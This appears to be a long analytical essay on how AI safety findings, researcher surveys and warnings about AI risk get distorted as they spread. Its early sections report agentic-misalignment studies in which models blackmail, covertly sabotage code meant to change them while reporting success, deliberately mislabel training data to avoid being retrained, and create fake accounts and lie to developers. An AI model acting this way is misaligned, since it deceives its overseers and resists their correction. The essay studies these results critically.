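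Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the original study by arguing that Claude should not blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic story. That is a reasonable standard for judging safety training, but it doesn't show how models would behave in ordinary use, which was Summerfield and colleagues' question.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic published an account of the cause and the fix in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations with users in which the model did not act as an agent with tools such as email. In situations this training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it first trained on. It treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

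Several experiments support this. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, presumably because the name Claude prompted it to act as its safety-trained character. Training it on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were unrelated to blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories and documents about Claude's intended values reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

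Training Claude on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, the rate fell to about 3%. Training Claude to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas was even more efficient. It needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on similar scenarios, and it probably generalised better because it did not resemble the test.

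Claude Opus 4.5 and later models improved greatly, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety in other situations. They point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also scored close to zero on blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

Anthropic gave a simpler explanation in its announcement on X, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, then added, "Maybe me too". Futurism's *Blame Game* reported that Anthropic was blaming the internet at large. The discussion had shifted from a gap in the company's safety training to whether people who warn of dangerous AI are to blame for it.

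*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a post on a rationalist forum, objected that the research seemed only vaguely related to hyperstition, the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. The criticism goes a little too far, since the experiments with stories do show that what a model reads about AI affects its behaviour. But the researchers added stories about well-behaved AI, and did not test what would happen without the stories about misaligned AI. A model could also have learned blackmail from fiction about desperate human employees. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction.

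Their explanation partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute. The critics who compared the model to an actor seem to have been largely right about why it wrote the threats. Anthropic was right that its safety training had failed, because a model with access to a real email account would still send the threats even if it was playing a villain.

### The follow-up in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They used an AI "auditor" to simulate workplaces for 14 models from six companies, then read the results for signs of harm. They describe models secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

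In the code scenario, researchers at a fictional AI project plan to remove a model's ability to express certain things about itself, and the AI agent running the experiment has already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In the example Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this when the fictional project leader asked detailed questions. Of the other eleven models in this test, only one interfered secretly, in one run.

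Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34 to 74%, and even a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they developed each scenario by testing it on a few models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did.

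The mislabelling experiment best addresses the earlier complaints about missing controls. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed an instruction that it had refused on ethical grounds. They kept the transcript fixed and changed only what they told the judge about how its answer would be used. When told that an honest answer would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. Stricter definitions sharply reduced the errors, although several Claude models then often declined to answer. The effect was much weaker in other companies' models, but the researchers had picked topics that Claude models tend to care about.

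Since only one detail changed, this is better evidence than the original blackmail test that a model will depart from its instructions because of the consequences it expects. But a wrong label in a data file is far less dramatic than a man's affair and is unlikely to make headlines as the affair did, even though companies increasingly rely on AI models to grade other AI models.

There have also been incidents outside fictional offices. Lynch and colleagues cite an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software developer who had rejected its code, apparently to make the developer reconsider. Semafor reported that, according to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI models had targeted real people during safety tests. One Claude model created fake accounts to urge a developer to accept malicious code, then lied about it. The institute was testing the models' ability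 to carry out cyberattacks, so the models were partly doing what it had asked. Neither case is blackmail, but the claim that such behaviour never happens outside simulations now holds only if the behaviour is defined narrowly.

### Apple's puzzles and a joke reply

In June 2025, a team at Apple published a paper whose result appealed to a different audience. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

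On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room to continue. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, and the Guardian put the phrase in a headline. The researchers also acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, but this caveat was much less widely repeated. Gary Marcus titled a newsletter post about the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?" (large language models), though he conceded in the text that many people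 also fail at the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles tested, with eight disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Apple's paper, appeared within days. Its authors were Alex Lawsen, who worked at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and "C. Opus", Anthropic's Claude Opus. The reply argued that the models had run out of space to write down their moves, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and that models could solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles if allowed to answer with a short computer program. People who disliked Apple's conclusion shared it as a refutation. Lawsen then explained in a blog post that the reply had started as a joke, that Claude had written most of it, and that it contained mistakes.

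The objection to the Apple team's river-crossing test was written as a joke, but it was correct. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, so the Apple team was marking models wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. This explains only some of the failures, because the models also failed on versions with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

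The argument about space is weaker. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13. The models were already failing at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves.

A sudden collapse may reflect a small, constant chance of error on each move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error. It will complete a 7-disk puzzle 88% of the time, a 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and a 12-disk puzzle only 2% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for why models showed less working on the hardest puzzles.

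*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later replication, partly supported both sides. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks even when they could solve it in stages, so a lack of output space was not the only problem. But they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because with a boat that holds four, repeating one simple pattern gets any number of pairs across.

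The Apple result was partly sound, and it concerned models from early 2025. Neither the result nor its flaws showed whether language models can reason.

### METR's graph

METR's own summary of its time-horizon study omitted the 50% success rate, and the curve behind each point on the graph makes it easier to see why that matters. In a simplified form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$ is

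$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly 50%.

METR found that models' time horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which makes $b$ about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks that take people about 17 seconds. METR didn't measure reliability that precisely, and the curve may not hold so far from the 50% point, but anyone who thinks a "one hour" horizon means they can safely hand a model an hour of work is badly mistaken.

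Some critics also misread the graph by taking the wide uncertainty in a single model's estimate as proof that the trend was worthless. Others wrongly assumed that a one-hour horizon meant the AI itself worked for an hour.

The disagreement about human timings concerns a trend of one doubling every seven months for six years, or about 10.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times were right for short tasks but three times too high for the longest ones, as could happen if the people it paid by the hour worked slowly on them. The true growth would then be about 8.7 doublings, or one every 8.3 months. METR is right that this barely changes the trend.

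A forecast based on the trend would change more. If a model's horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, the model would need about four years and four months to reach tasks that take a person a working month of 167 hours. If its horizon is actually 20 minutes and doubles every 8.3 months, it would need more than six years. Both sides can therefore be partly right, depending on whether they are arguing about the past or the future.

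METR's follow-up studies and its note on the graph's limitations were unusually direct corrections, but even careful readers can lose the qualifications. In a paper calling for more rigour in AI research, Summerfield and colleagues mention in passing that, by one estimate, the length of task AI systems can pursue autonomously is doubling every seven months. They don't mention that the estimate is for software tasks and a 50% success rate.

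### What survived and what didn't

People kept repeating the most vivid part of each result (the 96%, the "collapse" and the seven months) but dropped the conditions under which the researchers had measured it. The researchers had published these conditions, but a person who shares a chart or a headline number has to add them separately, and many don't.

Criticisms lost their qualifications in the same way as people repeated them. People cited Lynch's remark about "hundreds of prompts" as evidence that the blackmail result was fake, although the same thread included results for other companies' models, for which the prompts had not been tuned. People also treated Lawsen's joke as a refutation. Nostalgebraist found that a more realistic scenario nearly eliminated blackmail but left other misbehaviour. That finding would be useful to both sides, and perhaps for that reason it suits neither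 as a slogan.

It is harder to establish whether corrections reached as many people as the original claims, because that would require view counts for both. The later errors suggest that many did not. A Fortune reporter still confused Claude with all 16 models almost a year after the study, and Atkins described a break-in that never happened. But Sacks made the point about engineered prompts on national television, so a correction can reach a large audience if someone prominent has a reason to repeat it, though its accuracy then depends on that person.

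A few prominent people clearly shaped how others understood these results, but they were not all on one side, and surveys of researchers are needed to tell whether their views were typical. Three famous cases also cannot show how often caveats disappear as results spread. These cases are famous because the claims spread and people fought over them, so results that reached the public with their caveats intact, or that everybody ignored, are unlikely to be among them. Estimating how often caveats disappear would require drawing safety papers at random, perhaps 200 from a single year, and following what people wrote about each one.

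## What researchers say when they are asked

On X, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun put it below 1%. Field (2025) cites both posts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart prominent researchers are. When a research team asked more than a thousand AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Someone who had seen only the two posts might think the field is split between people certain of disaster and people certain of safety.

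### A survey of published researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 and described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The answers are three years old, which is a long time in AI, so they are better evidence about how such surveys work than about what researchers think now.

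The team wrote three versions of its question about extinction and showed each person at most one. In every version, it asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
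| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities, on average, than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely outcome. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, too large to put down to chance, and the 2022 edition of the survey had a similar gap. Perhaps describing a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

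The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. An activist can therefore report that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance of extinction, while a sceptic can report from the same answers that the typical researcher says 5%. Both would probably leave out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

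About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they were divided on whether to slow down. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one.

Wording had an even larger effect on predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. People also gave later forecasts when asked how likely success was by a given year than when asked which year it would reach a given likelihood. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from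 AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

### The people who didn't reply

The ordinary margin of error on the 70% figure for safety research is about 2.5 points either way. That covers only the luck of the draw. If a share $r$ of the people contacted reply, a share $a$ of those agree with a statement, and a share $b$ of the others would have agreed, then the true level of agreement is

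$$ra + (1-r)b$$

With $r = 0.15$ and $a = 0.7$, the result is 10.5% if none of the people who ignored the email would have agreed and 95.5% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that non-response had skewed the answers and found none that would matter much. The finding that a majority supports more safety research is fairly robust, because it holds as long as about 46% of the 85% who didn't respond share that view. A result of 55% would be much less robust. Emailing ten times as many people would shrink the 2.5 points of sampling error but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from non-response.

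Field's survey had a lower response rate and a far smaller sample. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10%) replied. The list also included doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship that funded the work.

Field concludes that the respondents held two broad outlooks. Some see AI as a controllable tool that people can simply switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. But many people don't fit either description. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Those figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible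 because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Quoting only one of the figures therefore gives a misleading idea of what these people think.

The comparison between professions is even weaker. Safety researchers disagreed much more than other respondents with the claim that the risks are overstated, but their average on every question in the results table is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven safety researchers responded.

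Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts were less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also explain the familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field tried to change minds directly by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so a comparison between two texts could reliably detect only a very large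 difference, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations.

The paper's abstract contains an error of a kind that usually appears later, when other people summarise a study. It states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Others had heard of it or knew a little about it.

### Who counts as an expert

Any survey of experts needs a rule for deciding who counts as one, and reasonable rules pick out very different people. Moreira and colleagues considered three lists and chose *Time* magazine's list of 100 people. Five of the 39 members of a UN advisory body on AI were also on *Time*'s list, as was one of the 14 members of an OECD working party. Government representatives made up 71% of the OECD group, while a third of the people on *Time*'s list were senior executives.

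A self-selected audience's views can be even further from those of published researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer to a version of the first question in the table above was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the published researchers. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys. Even so, most of the gap is probably due to who decided to come. Self-selection may skew the replies to a thread about extinction in the same way.

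Employees of AI companies know the newest models best, but they are among the least typical experts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

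Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among Anthropic staff and other Americans. The two groups seem to reason alike about jobs but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Staff may hold their beliefs because of what they see at work. Among people who use AI for their jobs, 59% of staff and 26% of other Americans said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees have a financial interest in its success. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, but asking new recruits in their first week and again a year later would help.

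Experts in other surveys are also more hopeful than the public. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there was a "night and day" gap between a worried public and optimistic AI insiders. People who follow AI mainly through warnings from well-known scientists might have expected the opposite.

### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asks a standing panel questions about AI every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Members make predictions on the same subjects repeatedly, so the institute can see whether the same people change their minds.

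In April and May 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answered questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The questions defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

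The median expert's forecast of even odds of AGI by 2050 depends on a condition, but people will tend to repeat it as "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the "if". Someone who gave exactly the median expert's answers would put the chance of arrival, if the condition holds, at one in four by 2039 and three in four by 2065. With an 80% chance that the condition holds, this person would reach even odds overall in about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The one in four chance by 2039 falls within the working life of most people now in the field.

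The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, because nobody can look up whether it does. A panellist who thought AGI would arrive in 2035, but that most of the panel wouldn't agree it had arrived until 2045, should have answered 2045.

A similar device had already caused trouble in the panel's first survey, in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. An answer of 60% for slow progress could come from someone 60% sure that progress would be unmistakably slow, or from someone certain that the outcome would be ambiguous and would divide the panel 60 to 40. According to comments under the institute's launch post, a reader noticed that the report had misstated what the answers meant, and the institute then corrected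 both the report and the post.

In its next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to improve by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
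| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve.

An Anthropic researcher's post in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave a far less extreme catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050. The post was well outside the middle of this group's opinion, though the panel answered before the events of that summer and could be wrong.

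The experts surveyed were slow to anticipate one recent development. Their median forecast for the longest task an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's time-horizon measure, was 3.4 hours. The institute notes that METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Reports about the panel can also leave out important details. Good Judgment, the firm that recruits superforecasters, complained about a summary of their views on when AI would beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report gave a very different picture. The firm has a commercial reason to play down AI forecasters, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

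### What researchers think their colleagues believe

None of these surveys included a direct test for pluralistic ignorance, in which researchers would estimate how many of their colleagues share their views. Economists ran such a test with married men in Saudi Arabia.

Grace and colleagues came closest to testing for pluralistic ignorance. They asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The answers show how unusual respondents felt, but not whether they were right. Respondents also gave their own forecasts, so someone with the data could check whether those who felt typical were. If many people with average forecasts felt like outsiders, that would be a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

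Asked in another question how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Some researchers may think that mostly uninformed people worry, without realising how many of their colleagues do too. But respondents could have taken "people" to mean the general public and the concerns to include killer robots from films, in which case the two answers are consistent.

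The panel's questions about its own future votes don't settle this either, because they are about what colleagues will say years from now. They could provide a test in 2030, when the institute can compare the predicted votes with the real ones.

Surveys also cover AI risk in general and almost never a particular paper. The panel's forecasts about METR's time horizon are a partial exception, but the panel predicted only how the measure would change, not whether it is sound. Nobody has asked a defined group of researchers whether Anthropic's blackmail experiment is evidence about how models behave in ordinary use.

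Finding out would not be very expensive. About 400 informed answers would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If 15% of researchers reply and a fifth of those have read the paper, getting 400 would take around 13,000 emails, fewer than Grace and colleagues sent. Paying $50 for each of the 2,000 replies would cost $100,000. Adding a few questions to an already planned survey would cost much less.

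### Signatures without a denominator

When there are no surveys, people often point to signed statements. The best known dates from May 2023, when many leading AI scientists signed a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was so short that people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could easily sign it, so readers can learn very little from the list of names about how large the signatories thought the risk was.

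In a 2022 survey, before the statement, the median answer to the first extinction question was 5% and the mean was 15.7%. In October 2023, after months of headlines about the statement, the median was still 5% and the mean was 16.2%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. This suggests that the statement revealed a worry many researchers already had and persuaded few others. The evidence is limited, since only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, so opposite influences may have cancelled out.

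On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By the organisers' count, over 1,000 people signed it within a week. For comparison, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in six conferences and journals in a single year. If every signatory were on that list, they would make up less than 5% of it, and some, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, are not AI researchers.

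The 95% who didn't sign the statement don't necessarily oppose it. Some never saw it, some agreed but hope to work with Anthropic, and some don't sign statements. The people who signed may not all have meant the same thing either. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster, and these groups presumably have different complaints about the company.

A signature can be better evidence of sincerity than an anonymous answer, because a researcher who publicly criticises a likely employer or funder is taking a risk and probably means it. But a famous name near the top of a list also puts pressure on colleagues to sign. Organisers could avoid much of this problem by sending the statement to a fixed list of people, letting them sign or decline, and publishing how many signed, declined or did not respond.

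### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A month before that statement, three METR researchers addressed a narrower question in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

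The review and the November statement are compatible, though someone could easily post them side by side as proof that experts contradict one another. A company can have models that pose little danger in July and still be reckless about what it plans to build next. The review's reason for agreeing that risk was low offers little reassurance about future models, which will be more capable.

The reviewers could be this specific because they had a detailed argument to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which someone signing a one-sentence statement can't do. The claims are still hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that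 there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment tests.

Expert review avoids the problem of a missing denominator, but it also relies on a very small sample. Three colleagues who read the same document provide something closer to one independent opinion than to three. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. After the company commented, the reviewers altered some wording and clarified a few points, but they say their conclusions did not change.

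METR has disagreed with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

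For the November work, METR had much more access to private information, but readers saw less of the evidence it relied on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts would want to see it for themselves.

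## How claims reach the public

Most people will never read METR's review of Anthropic's risk report or a survey of AI researchers. But in September 2026, many of them saw a thread on X in which Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The thread was testimony about what people inside the companies believe, with no experiment or measurement. Even accurate testimony of that kind can't show that the beliefs are correct.

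### The thread and its first week

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher".

His opening post accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can make itself more capable. Two posts later, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that executives toned this down in the press. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,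 2026) pointed out that he did not call the safety work fake.

The thread went up on the evening of 8 September, American time. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that sceptics noticed the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread began. He wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at the company believed, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

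*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, soon echoed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But a count of endorsements would miss that, as paddo points out, Amodei and Coxon agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei had just published an essay saying that "pacing" AI did not mean halting its development.

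On 9 September, TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported on Coxon's interview with the television journalist Anderson Cooper. By then the opening post had over 100 million views. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, treated these views as 100 million different people. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduced the post on 12 September with 167 million views. The count was 169 million the next morning, the same figure shown in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) on 15 September. Nearly all the views therefore came within five days.

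Coxon's post about what researchers believe, the more careful part of the thread, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, less than a quarter of the opening post's total. Hubinger's reply, which quoted that post, had 37.2 million views the same day, so more people may have seen Coxon's sentence quoted under Hubinger's number than on its own.

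### From a personal estimate to a deadline

Hubinger gave a personal estimate for a ten-year period, and his post did not explain how he reached it. Many retellings kept the number but attributed it to someone else or changed its meaning.

Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the estimate correctly in the text, but the headline gave it to Coxon and moved the deadline forward by about six years. Coxon had written about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years, so the headline combined one man's date with the other man's number. The difference matters. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the 4.3 years from the thread to the end of 2030 is

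$$1 - 0.9^{4.3/10} \approx 4.4\%$$

The headline therefore stated a risk more than twice as high as Hubinger's minimum implies for that period. The risk might not be spread evenly over time, though. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 would put more of the risk before 2030, and someone who expects it in 2034 would put less there.

Small changes of wording also made the statement firmer. Stanciuc quoted Hubinger's "not clearly on track" accurately, but then paraphrased it as meaning that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, a point Hubinger had left open. Stanciuc did warn readers to be careful about what such a probability means.

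Coverage more often turned a reported belief into a prediction. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026), an editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen, presented the fear that Coxon had described among AI researchers as his own warning. The Associated Press was more cautious than Coxon, attributing the belief to "some" people working on AI rather than to "the people building AI". TMZ first reported Coxon as saying that nobody needed to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. Two days later, its *Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) promised to reveal "how much time we have left".

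Journalists weren't responsible for all of this, since Coxon seems to have made stronger claims in interviews than in the thread. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) links to the BBC and quotes Coxon as saying there was "a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". Kohout then writes that a current Anthropic employee backed him, and links to Hubinger's reply. But Hubinger was replying to the sentence about what AI researchers believe. A 10% chance over ten years is not obviously a "strong chance" in the "immediate future", and the reader has no way to see that Hubinger was endorsing a different statement.

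Endorsements also grew as they were repeated. Lichtenberg attributed the words "broadly accurate" to Benton alone, but paddo, citing Lichtenberg's article, attributed them to both Benton and Marks. Marks had referred more vaguely to AI's potential to cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could be similarly bad, and fairly complained that "AI" was too imprecise a name for the hazard. Adding Marks to a list of people who expect extinction hides that he included other outcomes, which the people on the list might rate very differently.

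Later retellings were not always less accurate. More than a month later, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gave Hubinger's probability and period correctly. But it said Coxon had resigned "days earlier", which made a reply that came after 83 minutes look like a separate warning.

### Why this warning spread so far

Earlier departures from AI companies over safety had drawn much less attention. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two resignation announcements. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was more senior.

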